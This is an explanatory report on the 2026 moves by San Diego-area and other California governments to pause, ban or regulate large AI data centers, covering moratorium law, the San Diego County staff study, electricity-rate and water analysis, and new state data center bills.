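# Data Center Bans and Moratoriums in the San Diego Area, 2026

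## What a data center is and how a California city can stop one

In 2026, local governments in and around San Diego, California, moved to restrict large data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and most online services. San Diego County studied them, the city of Escondido paused them in August, and the city of Poway voted in September to ban them. On October 27, the San Diego City Council adopted a citywide moratorium after it emerged that a developer was considering a 400-megawatt facility on Navy land. The effect of these votes depends on state law, which sets different rules for a pause, a permanent ban and a popular vote.

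### Servers, power and heat

A data center is a building that houses computer servers with their power supply and cooling. California's statutory definition dates from September 21, 2026, when the governor signed Senate Bill 887. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), covers a facility, or part of one, that holds computing equipment "for the primary purpose of processing, storing, or distributing electronic data." Without the word "primary," the definition could cover nearly every hospital, bank and university, since they run some servers of their own. The ordinance in Alhambra, a Los Angeles County city with a data center ban on its November ballot, explicitly excludes equipment that only supports another use on the same site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3* (2026). San Diego County's study counts a data center as large if it has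 more than 1,000 servers on one site.

AI has increased the scale of data centers. The San Diego County Board of Supervisors' *Minute Order No. 4* (2026), a record of the board's January 14 action, describes the typical AI data center as covering hundreds of thousands to millions of square feet and containing thousands of connected graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once. Training a large language model keeps thousands of GPUs busy on the same job, often for weeks, whereas an ordinary web server spends much of its time waiting for requests. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so more computing in the same room requires more cooling. Operators can remove the heat with chillers and fans, which use more electricity, or by evaporating water, which uses less electricity but more water.

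A data center proposed in Monterey Park, east of Los Angeles, was planned for a maximum load of about 49.9 megawatts, including a "critical load" of 36, according to city records cited by *California Moratoria*, an online tracker. Critical load normally means the computing equipment, so most of the remaining 14 megawatts or so is presumably for cooling and electrical losses. The plans also included 14 backup diesel generators.

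A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a building draws electricity at a given moment. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* says that five data centers proposed there would draw up to 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes. At that rate, 1 MW serves roughly 800 homes, 100 MW about 81,000, and 1,000 MW, close to the full output of a large nuclear reactor, about 813,000. The 400 MW under discussion in San Diego would serve about 325,000 homes. These figures are rough because they compare a data center's maximum draw with a home's average use. San Diego homes also probably use less electricity than Seattle homes because the climate is milder, so the same power would serve more of them.

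### Who decides, and how much choice they have

The city council controls land use inside city limits, and the county board of supervisors controls it in unincorporated areas, which are outside any city. The federal government controls the use of federal land, so San Diego's council had little power over the Navy site, according to Sitton (2026) in *City council unanimously pauses data center construction*.

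A city's power to stop a data center depends on the type of permit the project needs. Under discretionary review, officials weigh a project on its merits and may refuse it or attach conditions. Under ministerial, or "by-right", approval, staff check the plans against fixed rules and must issue the permit if the plans comply, even if the project is unpopular. If a zoning code doesn't mention data centers, staff place them in the nearest existing category, which determines the type of approval they need.

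San Diego County had no rules specific to data centers, but its existing code gave it discretion over large ones. The county explains on its public information page that it would class a large data center as "Major Impact Services and Utilities," which requires a Major Use Permit. The permit process may include environmental review, public notice and hearings. In Oakley, in the San Francisco Bay Area, the municipal code neither defined nor regulated data centers, according to the tracker *California Moratoria* (2026), so the city council adopted a moratorium in April.

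Projects that need a discretionary permit are also subject to the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). The lead agency, usually the city or county that must approve the project, first checks whether an exemption applies. If none does, it studies the project's likely effects. The agency prepares a negative declaration if it finds that the project will have no significant effect on the environment, or a mitigated negative declaration if changes to the project will avoid or reduce such effects. If the project may still do significant harm, the agency prepares an environmental impact report, which is by far the longest of the three documents. The agency can still approve a damaging project if it explains why the benefits outweigh the damage, but the review takes time and opponents can challenge it in court.

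SB 887 removes CEQA's categorical exemptions, which cover types of projects the state presumes harmless, for data centers. The exceptions include publicly owned data centers and publicly funded national security ones. The law firm Manatt's *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers*, written before the bill passed, argued that this would probably change little in practice because large projects seldom qualify for those exemptions. That argument seems correct but incomplete.

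A shorter provision of the same act may matter more. It applies CEQA to data center entitlements "notwithstanding any other law," which on its face could include permits that a city would otherwise issue ministerially. GovTech described the bill that way in June. It is unclear how courts will read the provision, and SB 887 should not take effect until January 1, 2027, because it is an ordinary majority-vote bill. The act also lets the governor certify a project for faster CEQA procedures if the applicant meets many conditions, including paying the full cost of its grid connection in advance and using either recycled water with efficient cooling or cooling that needs no water.

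On November 3, voters rejected Proposition 45, which would have loosened CEQA by setting deadlines on environmental reviews and lawsuits for several kinds of project (Reyes-Velarde, 2026, *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*). The Center for Biological Diversity, which opposed the measure, reported in *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026) that roughly 56% had voted "no" with about 76% of ballots counted. It included data centers among the projects that it said would have escaped thorough review.

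### Four instruments and who can undo them

A resolution is a formal statement or instruction that a council passes by simple majority. It can direct staff to study data centers, ask another government for something or record the council's opposition. It does not change the zoning code, and a developer with a valid application can ignore it. A council majority can rescind a resolution as soon as the next meeting. In July, Alhambra's council used a resolution to ask Los Angeles County to put the city's ban on the November ballot, but the ban itself was in a separate ordinance.

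A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications while a government writes rules. California cities usually impose one by urgency ordinance, a local law that takes effect at once if the council finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9235* exempts urgency ordinances passed by four-fifths of the council from the 30-day wait that applies to ordinary city ordinances after final passage. Public.Law's *CA Elec Code Section 9141* has a matching rule for counties. Without that wait, opponents have no time to petition for a referendum. A moratorium lasts until it expires, unless the council repeals it early or a court strikes it down.

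A city council can ban data centers permanently by amending the zoning code through the ordinary process of public hearings and a majority vote. The council doesn't need to find an immediate threat, and a court will generally consider only whether the ban is reasonably related to the public welfare. In September, Poway's council voted for a narrow ban that prohibits third-party AI companies from building standalone data centers anywhere in the city, according to Times of San Diego's *Poway council votes to ban artificial intelligence data centers* (2026).

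A later council can repeal a council ban by the same majority that passed it. Voters can also block a ban before it takes effect. Under the general state procedure, a petition signed by 10% of a city's registered voters within the 30-day window suspends the ordinance, and the council must then repeal it or put it to the voters. Charter cities may set their own petition rules.

A ban by ballot measure is much harder to reverse. It needs a majority of the votes cast, and either the council or a citizens' petition can put it on the ballot. Under section 9217 of the Elections Code, only another public vote can amend or repeal an ordinance adopted by voters, unless the measure provides otherwise. A future council that wants the tax revenue from a data center would have to persuade voters first. Courts can still strike down a voter-approved ban that conflicts with state or federal law. Cities can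 also combine these methods, as Monterey Park did when it used a moratorium, a council ordinance and a ballot measure within six months.

### Section 65858, step by step

The rules for moratoriums are in section 65858 of the California Government Code. FindLaw has the text as it stood on January 1, 2026, and the history note in the City of Sebastopol's copy says the last amendment took effect in January 2002. The section lets a council or board skip the usual zoning procedures and prohibit a use that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal. The proposal need not exist yet, but the council, planning commission or planning department must be considering or studying one, or intend to study one within a reasonable time.

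The ordinance must then include findings that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat" and that approving more permits would result in that threat. These findings are the parts most open to attack in court. In 2016 Huntington Park, a small city in Los Angeles County, considered an urgency ordinance against new charter schools, and it based the one it adopted on "numerous inquiries and requests" from school operators. The California Court of Appeal (2019) held the ordinance invalid as a matter of law because inquiries did not amount to a current and immediate threat. The law firm KMTG notes in its summary that nobody had submitted an application. The California Attorney General (2023) has since cited the case, in a letter on urgency ordinances and housing, as support for the rule that an ordinance without the required showing is invalid.

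Escondido's moratorium may conflict with that precedent. In *Escondido approves moratorium on data centers*, Puterski (2026) quoted a senior city planner as saying that the city had no applications or inquiries from data center developers, which is less than Huntington Park had. The moratorium may never be challenged in court, since a lawsuit needs someone who wants to build. Imperial County, directly east of San Diego County, appears to have had a stronger legal basis in June, when its supervisors paused both pending and future projects (inewsource, 2026).

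A city can withhold approval during a moratorium, but it risks losing in court if it uses section 65858 to refuse to process applications. The section concerns uses and the permits for them. In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), a California Court of Appeal case, home builders successfully challenged San Juan Capistrano's refusal to process development applications.

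The council must adopt the ordinance by a four-fifths vote. That means four votes on a five-member council and eight on San Diego's nine-member council, so two dissenters can defeat the ordinance on either. The first ordinance lasts 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the council may extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Each extension needs the same findings and the same four-fifths vote, and the statute allows no more than two. A council that gives notice and holds a hearing before the first vote may instead take a single extension of 22 months and 15 days. Both routes add up to two years, but the second takes longer to start and requires two council votes instead of three.

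Ten days before the ordinance or any extension expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the condition that led to the moratorium. It can pass another moratorium for the same property only in response to a different event or set of circumstances.

The dates for the first year are from Monterey Park's actual moratorium. The entries from January 2027 onward show how long the moratorium could have lasted if the city had extended it a second time.

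| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 21, 2026 | Council adopts the urgency ordinance |
| 35 | February 25, 2026 | First written report due |
| 42 | March 4, 2026 | Council adopts the first extension |
| 45 | March 7, 2026 | Original ordinance would have lapsed |
| 355 | January 11, 2027 | Second report due |
| 365 | January 21, 2027 | First extension ends, unless the council votes for another year |
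| 720 | January 11, 2028 | Final report due |
| 730 | January 21, 2028 | Last possible day |

*California Moratoria* gives January 21, 2027, as the end of the first extension, but a strict count from March 7 would end it on January 22. A cautious city would use the earlier date.

Forty-five days is very little time to write a zoning code. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors restrictions, recommends at least 180 days in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* so residents can take part. A California city that wants 180 days or more will need at least one extension.

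San Diego is a charter city, which means it governs itself under its own voter-approved charter. Much of the state's zoning law applies to charter cities only if they adopt it, but Section 65858 expressly covers any "city, including a charter city." The Legislature added those words to the section, since the older version in *Bank of the Orient v. Town of Tiburon* (1990) referred only to "the legislative body." The Legislative Counsel's digest in *Assembly Bill No. 2557* (2016) describes the power the same way. A San Diego moratorium under this section therefore needs the same findings as one in a small town and expires after the same two years.

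## San Diego County studies large data centers (January to July 2026)

San Diego County began considering data centers seven months before Escondido's moratorium. On January 14, its Board of Supervisors voted 5-0 to have staff study how large AI data centers would affect the unincorporated area and how the county could limit the damage. Supervisor Jim Desmond, a Republican running for Congress, proposed the study to the board, which had a 3-2 Democratic majority. Desmond said he wasn't opposed to data centers but wanted the county to be ready if large ones arrived (Fox, 2026, *San Diego County will consider regulating AI data centers*).

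### The battery precedent

Desmond based his case on the county's experience with battery energy storage systems, large banks of batteries that store electricity for the grid. Developers had proposed these projects before the county had written rules for them, so staff could approve one without standards for hazards such as toxic smoke or thermal runaway, in which one overheating battery cell sets off its neighbors. In May 2024, a fire at a battery plant in Otay Mesa, near the Mexican border, had kept reigniting for days. According to the minutes of the San Diego County Board of Supervisors, Desmond warned in his proposal that the county could also face a rush of data center applications with only a standard permit process to handle them.

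The study needed $150,000, of which $115,000 was for consultants and $35,000 was to replace program revenue that staff would otherwise have brought in. The county took $135,000 of this from its planning department's battery storage budget, where costs had been lower than expected. The same staff were to work on both data centers and battery storage.

The comparison with batteries is only partly convincing, because the county could already refuse a large data center its Major Use Permit. It lacked written standards for water, noise and power that would help developers know what to expect and make decisions more consistent. County permits can also do little about electricity rates, one of Desmond's main concerns, because the California Public Utilities Commission sets the rates of San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), the region's private utility.

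The Board gave staff 180 days to study large data centers. It asked how many existing and proposed data centers the county had, where zoning would allow large ones, and how the public could take part in a decision. It also asked about the effects on electricity rates, water, infrastructure, air quality, noise, fire risk and emergency response. Staff were also to suggest remedies, which could include limits on water use, minimum distances from homes and schools, and a requirement that developers pay for the utility equipment they need.

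One of the Board's questions, about AI displacing local workers, had little to do with land use. A company in San Diego can replace staff with an AI model running in Virginia, so refusing a data center would do almost nothing to protect those jobs.

### About 20 small data centers

Staff sent the Board their memo on July 14. They counted about 20 data centers in the region, all small, drawing about 25 MW in total. None was in the unincorporated area. For comparison, the Board's January item described a single 100 MW data center as "moderately-sized."

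The memo's figures are inconsistent, however. Staff gave a range of 50 to 500 kilowatts for each center, so 20 centers would draw between 1 and 10 MW. To reach 25 MW, they would have to average 1,250 kilowatts each, two and a half times the stated maximum. A few centers may be much larger than the range allows, or the two figures may measure different things, such as actual use and the capacity of the electrical connection. Either way, 25 MW is better read as a rough indication of size than as a measurement.

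Staff expected further growth to be limited and small, which was reasonable because SDG&E's rates are among the highest in the country and electricity is one of a data center's main running costs. But the forecast was based on 20 small buildings, and a single large one could prove it wrong. In October, a developer proposed a data center near Old Town, as KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported. At 400 MW, it would draw 16 times as much power as all the existing centers in the staff count combined. The site is inside the City of San Diego, so the proposal doesn't disprove a forecast about the unincorporated area, but it suggests that high electricity prices won't necessarily keep large developers away.

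### When a large customer raises everyone's rates

Staff found that a large new customer can lower or raise everyone else's electricity rates, because much of a utility's spending, for example on power lines and wildfire prevention, changes little with the amount of electricity it sells.

Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A new data center then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the amount it would use if it drew 114 MW nonstop. If serving it adds $50 million a year in fixed costs, the charge falls to about 9.5 cents for everyone. If serving it adds $200 million and the utility spreads that over all its customers, the charge rises to about 10.9 cents. At $100 million, the charge stays at 10 cents because the data center adds as much fixed cost per kilowatt-hour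 as the existing customers do.

If the data center in the cheaper case closes after a few years, the remaining customers still owe the extra $50 million a year, and they pay about 10.5 cents. Utilities can reduce this risk by requiring the data center to pay in advance or sign a long contract with a minimum bill.

The national evidence through 2024 mostly fits the case in which new demand lowers rates. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) compared states and found that growth in electricity demand had tended to reduce average retail prices. Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest utility in northern California, has estimated that each additional 1,000 MW of data center demand could cut its customers' bills by 1% to 2%. The utility has a financial interest in attracting data centers because it earns a return on the lines and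 substations it builds for them. The state comparison is more independent, but it covers years when few data centers approached the size of those now under construction.

Evidence from places with many data centers is less encouraging. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that existing rates divided costs fairly. But it projected that rapid data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the system would need so many new power plants and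 lines.

California has no auction like PJM's, so San Diego wouldn't see the same price jump in the same way. But California utilities must contract for enough generating capacity, and a shortage would make those contracts more expensive. Because SDG&E has high fixed costs, its customers could gain more than most from spreading those costs over more sales. A small data center on a line with spare capacity would probably lower their rates, but one that needed a new transmission line could easily raise them unless its owner paid for the line.

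People on both sides of the debate say that data centers should pay their own way, but they disagree about how to ensure it. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, has argued in other states that regulators shouldn't treat data centers differently from other customers of the same size. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, argues that ordinary rules already leave other customers paying some of data centers' costs. It calculated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed on more than $4 billion of data center connection costs to all customers in a single year. The coalition's principle is sensible, since a factory drawing 100 MW strains a grid much as a data center does. A rule covering every very large customer would follow that principle and still protect households.

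### Ten acre-feet or 5,600

Staff expected new data centers to use about 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also noted that the largest facilities elsewhere use 5 million gallons a day. That is about 5,600 acre-feet a year, or about 560 times the staff estimate.

The figures differ because the 10 acre-feet is a forecast for the few small centers that staff thought likely, while the 5 million gallons is the daily use of a single very large facility of a kind that staff didn't expect. Water use also depends on the cooling method.

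The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site, or roughly 0.375 liters (a tenth of a gallon) per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 10 acre-feet would supply less than 4 MW of data centers for a year. Five million gallons a day would supply about 2,100 MW, so a facility that uses this much is either enormous or uses much more water per kilowatt-hour than average.

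A project in neighboring Imperial County falls between the two, with projected water use of about 750,000 gallons a day (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). The table compares these cases with the projected regional demand of 469,300 acre-feet a year.

| Case | Gallons a day | Acre-feet a year | Share of regional demand |
|---|---|---|---|
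| Staff forecast for new data centers | 8,900 | 10 | 0.002% |
| Imperial County project | 750,000 | 840 | 0.18% |
| 400 MW center at the 2023 national average | 950,000 | 1,065 | 0.23% |
| Largest facilities cited by staff | 5,000,000 | 5,600 | 1.2% |

Even the largest case is a small share of regional demand, but it could still strain local supplies because one water district would have to serve the whole facility, and evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when other demand is also highest. Much of the eastern unincorporated county has no imported water and depends on wells. In Borrego Springs, a desert town where pumping already exceeds what the aquifer can sustain, supplying 5,600 acre-feet a year would not be feasible, and 840 would be a serious problem.

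Staff also wrote that 95% of a data center's water use occurs offsite, mainly at the power plants that supply its electricity. The Berkeley estimates give a similar national average for 2023, with about 800 billion liters consumed offsite, or 92% of the combined onsite and offsite total.

The offsite share varies widely between data centers, however. With the same national power supply, it would be about 72% at a center that used 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for cooling and close to 100% at one with no evaporative cooling. The share also depends on the source of the electricity, because solar panels and wind turbines use very little water, while the national figure includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. San Diego's share could therefore be well below 95%.

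The offsite share is less useful to a local planner because most of that water evaporates elsewhere. The data center would still take 5 million gallons a day from its own district through local pipes.

### Generators, noise, fire and jobs

Large data centers keep diesel generators for power failures and run them regularly to test them. A 400 MW center would need about 112 generators at the ratio planned in Monterey Park. But the effect on regional air quality is modest in Northern Virginia, which has the most experience with data centers. JLARC found that data center generators there produced less than 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 0.1% or less of its carbon monoxide and fine particles.

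A regional average is a poor measure of the air next to the generators. Rural San Diego County also differs from Virginia in that SDG&E sometimes shuts off power to backcountry communities during high winds to keep its lines from starting wildfires. A data center on one of those circuits could run its generators for days at a time. A direct connection to a major transmission line would reduce that risk, so the county would need to know how a project would connect to the grid before judging its pollution.

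On-site power generation, one of the remedies on the Board's January list, could worsen air pollution. Solar panels with batteries would add no exhaust, but they need a lot of land to supply a large data center around the clock. Developers who need power quickly often choose gas turbines. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI used turbines to help power its first large data center, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. A rule that required on-site power without specifying the type could reduce demand on SDG&E's grid but increase air pollution for people nearby.

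Data center noise comes mostly from cooling equipment, which runs day and night. JLARC found that the sound was usually too quiet to damage hearing but could still disturb people living nearby, partly because it was constant and low in pitch. It recommended that Virginia let local governments require a sound study before they approve a project. San Diego County could ask for one during its permit review, when moving the cooling fans or adding a wall still costs little.

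Data centers share some of the fire risk of the battery projects that worried Desmond, because they use batteries to keep servers running until the generators start, and many of these batteries are now lithium-ion. They usually store much less energy, though. Five minutes of backup for Monterey Park's 36 MW of critical load would take 3 megawatt-hours, while a grid battery that delivers 250 MW for one hour stores 250 megawatt-hours. A smaller fire can still be very disruptive. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, led officials to shut down 647 public computer systems.

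Most of the jobs a data center creates are temporary. JLARC estimated that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 full-time workers once it opens, roughly half of them contractors. This helps explain why construction unions often support data centers that neighbors oppose. Fifty full-time jobs are a weak reason for a county to give up industrial land for decades, and the tax revenue from expensive computer equipment is probably a better one.

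### What the Board did next

Staff gave the supervisors four policy options. San Diego County's *Report Back on the Impacts of Large AI Data Centers Now Available* says these include workforce programs, changes to land use policy and lobbying for legislation. Of these, the county has the most direct power over land use. It could set standards for location, noise and water before anyone applied, but protecting ratepayers would depend on the state.

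The memo was for the Board's information only and did not put any of this into effect. By July 20, San Diego County's *Data Centers* listed the project as completed. Any further action would need a new public hearing.

The San Diego County Board of Supervisors' *Statement of Proceedings* (2026) records that on August 18 the supervisors voted 5-0 to lobby the state in support of Senate Bills 886 and 887, on a motion by the Board's chair, Terra Lawson-Remer, that Desmond seconded. SB 886 would require a separate electricity rate for data centers, according to KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills on final night*. SB 887 was the environmental review bill that the governor signed in September. The Board then unanimously endorsed 11 more state bills on utility costs and accountability.

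Lawson-Remer also chairs San Diego Community Power, a public agency that buys electricity for local customers, and made the case mainly on household bills. *Lawson-Remer Wins County Backing For Plan To Stop Big Tech Data Centers* (2026), from the supervisor's office, quotes Lawson-Remer as saying, "We can welcome new technology without handing Big Tech a blank check." In the same document, State Senator Steve Padilla, the San Diego Democrat who wrote both bills, said that well-planned data centers could support the grid and bring economic opportunity, but that unchecked ones raised energy costs and damaged the environment. Desmond had taken a similar position in January, which may be why the vote was unanimous again.

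The choice made sense for electricity rates, since only the state could act on them. But it left the gap Desmond had identified in the county's code, because neither the memo nor the August vote added standards for data centers. Other California counties moved faster to stop construction. Imperial County extended its moratorium to a full year on July 14, the day of the San Diego memo, as inewsource (2026) reported. Los Angeles County's planning director ordered a halt to large data centers in unincorporated areas in September, according to *LA County Issues Temporary Ban on Data Centers Across Unincorporated Areas* (2026). San Mateo County's supervisors adopted a 45-day moratorium in November, according to Maripuu's *San Mateo County supervisors approve temporary data center moratorium* (2026).

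## California's first data center bans (June to October 2026)

California's first data center ban grew out of opposition to one project in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles. The investment firm HMC StratCap bought an office property there in December 2024 and planned to replace the offices with a data center of about 250,000 square feet and just under 50 MW. The site was next to a park and less than 500 feet from the nearest home. Many residents heard of the plan only in late 2025, by word of mouth or on social media, and blamed the city for not telling them, according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*.

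Estimates of the project's electricity use vary. Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, says the data center would have used three times as much electricity as the entire city. *Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park*, from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, says it would have used twice as much as all the city's homes. They can't both be right, because the city's total includes its homes. At the Seattle ratio of about 813 homes per megawatt, the data center would have used as much electricity as roughly 41,000 homes, about twice as many as Monterey Park has.

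### From a pause to a popular vote

Monterey Park's council adopted a data center moratorium in January. On March 4 it extended the moratorium, put a ban on the June ballot and told staff to draft a separate ban that the council could pass sooner. City Attorney Karl Berger described these steps as overlapping safeguards.

StratCap had threatened to sue. Bryan Marsh, a StratCap executive, told the council that the company bought the land after the city assured it that a data center would be viable there. Berger replied that the company didn't appear to have a vested right, meaning a right to finish a project despite later rule changes. In California, a developer generally gains that right only by obtaining a building permit and then spending substantial money in reliance on it. StratCap had filed an application, but the city hadn't scheduled a hearing.

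The company withdrew its application in March, when the city had only a temporary moratorium. The council adopted the permanent ban on April 20 and declared data centers a public nuisance. On June 2, voters approved Measure NDC, which wrote the ban into the city's general plan, the document that guides its land use. In the early count, 86% of votes were in favor. Governing describes the measure as apparently the first data center ban in the country that voters enacted.

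Nobody ran a formal campaign against the measure, and StratCap had promised to stay out of it. The 86% vote therefore shows strong local feeling, but not how the ban would have fared against a well-funded opponent. Pacific Research Institute notes that a professional political consultant ran the committee supporting the ban. But residents had been pressing the council for months before it put the measure on the ballot, so the consultant's role doesn't explain their opposition to data centers.

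Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* that the measure's stated aims included preventing increases in residents' electricity rates and protecting air and water. The aim for electricity rates was beyond the city's power. Southern California Edison, the local utility, spreads its costs over millions of customers and has a peak demand of around 24,000 MW, so keeping out one 50 MW customer could hardly raise or lower a household's bill.

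### The industry's objection and the residents' reply

The Data Center Coalition said the vote signaled that the area was "closed for business." Khara Boender, the coalition's state policy director, argued that Monterey Park was giving up jobs, investment and tax revenue that would go to neighboring areas or other states.

The argument about jobs is weak, at least for permanent jobs, because Virginia estimates that a data center of this size needs only about 50 full-time workers. The loss of tax revenue is a more serious cost, but supporters of the ban mostly addressed a different concern. Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, which campaigned for the measure, said it would protect residents even if developers later paid to elect a friendlier council.

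Boender was probably right that some of the investment would go to nearby cities. The cities of Industry, Vernon, Commerce and Santa Fe Springs have been trying to attract data centers and other industry with fast permits and tax incentives. Industry and Vernon have only about 300 permanent residents each, so few local voters live with the drawbacks. Wong's group now opposes data centers in Industry, saying the pollution would harm residents of the 16 other cities and unincorporated communities that border it.

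If a data center is built in the City of Industry instead, Monterey Park loses the tax revenue and the region still gets much of the pollution. But the ban helps the people who would have lived closest to the data center, because noise and generator exhaust weaken with distance.

### Imperial County reverses itself

Imperial County residents were fighting for an environmental review of a data center proposed by Sebastian Rucci, a developer from Huntington Beach. Supporters said the facility, at about 950,000 square feet, would be the largest in California. Its published power demand is either 300 or 330 MW. At the Seattle ratio, that is enough power for at least 244,000 homes, in a county with about 180,000 people.

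Rucci argued that county rules allowed the project by right on industrial land, so CEQA didn't apply. Other developers made the same claim for their sites in the county. In April, the county's supervisors voted 4-1 to merge several parcels for Rucci's project, a key step toward construction.

State Senator Steve Padilla, whose district includes the Imperial Valley, accused the developer of making a "backroom deal" to avoid environmental review without any community input. The claim that there was no community input is overstated. Suzuki reported that opponents attended a planning commission hearing on the merger in December 2025, and the supervisors voted at a public meeting. But the hearing was about property lines, so it was a poor substitute for a study of water, noise and air pollution.

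The Sierra Club challenged the project in court. Local leaders also filed lawsuits and organized a ballot measure against it, according to CalMatters' *Imperial County, CA leaders challenging million-square-foot data center*.

On June 16, the supervisors unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium. All four who had supported the merger changed course. Two of them, Ryan Kelley and John Hawk, had wanted more technology projects to diversify the local economy, but now said the county could use more information and a pause. inewsource reported that the board would also appoint a 19-member committee, with seats for cities, business, labor, health care and environmental groups, to recommend rules by January 2027. In July, the supervisors extended the moratorium to a full year, which gives them time to act on the recommendations.

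Rucci, who had recently offered to move the data center farther from homes, said he would sue. Before the vote, he had argued that the board couldn't stop projects it had already approved. County Counsel Geoffrey Holbrook said that, as far as he knew, no pending application had vested rights. Holbrook probably has the better argument if Rucci can point only to the April vote, because a lot merger combines parcels but doesn't authorize construction. Rucci's case would be stronger if he could show that the county had delayed a permit it was required to issue.

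### Coachella and the count of 26

Coachella, a desert city about 75 miles north of the Imperial County project, went from a moratorium to a ban in about two months. In June, after hundreds of public comments, its council adopted a 45-day moratorium and ended a utility agreement with Stronghold Power Systems, which wanted to build a data center campus there. The council later extended the moratorium by 10 months, then in August permanently banned large data centers, with exceptions for some small ones that serve purposes such as storage, security and telecommunications.

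Stronghold's chief executive, Scott Bailey, wrote that the first phase alone could have produced $54 million a year in public revenue. KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* reports that this included money for schools and the local water district, so the city government would have received only part of it. The figure is the company's own estimate, but it is large enough for a small city that the council should have had it checked independently before deciding.

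City leaders said AI data centers didn't fit Coachella's long-term plans and raised concerns about the city's strained water supply and electrical infrastructure. Mayor Frank Figueroa credited community groups with the ban and said the council was "fixing what we did wrong." He also supports putting the ban to a public vote.

The Los Angeles Times reported in June that Alhambra had banned data centers in an update of its zoning code. KVCR later listed Alhambra among the cities still considering a ban, and its headline called Coachella the second city to ban data centers, which may be incorrect.

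Palm Springs adopted a 45-day moratorium on the night of Coachella's final vote because its zoning code didn't mention data centers and the council wanted to study them. In Adelanto, in the Mojave Desert, the planning commission rejected zoning changes that could have allowed data centers, but the city council can still adopt the changes. San Jose, which already has at least 40 data centers, has partnered with Pacific Gas and Electric to make it easier to build more.

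By October 22, cities and counties had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026), a republished CalMatters report. The count indicates how fast the idea spread, but it is less useful for judging where developers can build because it combines proposals and nonbinding resolutions with adopted laws. Even if all 26 measures were binding and came from different places, they would cover less than 5% of California's cities and counties, which number about 540.

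Opposition to data centers was more widespread than local bans. In a July poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed building an AI data center in their community (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). The question was about people's own communities, where opposition to almost any large industrial building tends to be highest.

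### What the Legislature passed

The Legislature had tried to regulate data centers in 2025 but achieved very little. Of four bills, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, which authorized a study of whether data centers were raising other customers' electricity costs. LAist reported that Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the ratepayer group the Utility Reform Network, called the law "toothless" because the regulator could already study the question. Newsom vetoed a bill on water reporting, saying he was reluctant to impose requirements without knowing their full effect on businesses and consumers. A bill on electricity disclosure stalled in committee.

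Lawmakers returned with a larger set of bills in 2026. On August 28 they announced a compromise on electricity costs, reached with Newsom's participation, and the main bills passed three days later. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises developers, described the result as "managed growth rather than a statewide moratorium." On September 21, Newsom signed seven data center bills, listed in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). The table also includes SB 978, which failed.

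| Bill | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 886 | Special electricity rates that make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need | Signed |
| AB 2383 | Companion to SB 886, with rules on generation costs and long-term commitments | Signed |
| SB 887 | CEQA review for data centers, with faster handling of lawsuits for projects that meet strict conditions | Signed |
| SB 978 | Special rates for data centers of 75 MW or more, and labor standards for building them | Died in committee |
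| SB 1168 | A surcharge on large data centers as introduced; a review by the utilities commission as passed | Signed |
| AB 1577 | Energy reports to the state, and energy and noise estimates for local governments | Signed |
| AB 2469 | No local approval of a new or expanded data center until the developer discloses projected water use | Signed |
| AB 2619 | Reports from operators on their water sources and consumption | Signed |

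SB 886 and AB 2383 aim to keep data centers from raising everyone else's electricity rates. The California Public Utilities Commission must set new rates, which should make data centers cover the transmission upgrades and generation they need. According to *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, data centers will also pay a larger share of wildfire prevention and liability costs than they do now. Pillsbury also expects minimum payments and early-termination charges.

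Developers will also have to disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data center elsewhere. The California Energy Commission has counted requests for 18.7 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than enough to power every household in the state. Some of those requests are speculative, and if a utility builds for a data center that never opens, it has to recover the cost from someone else.

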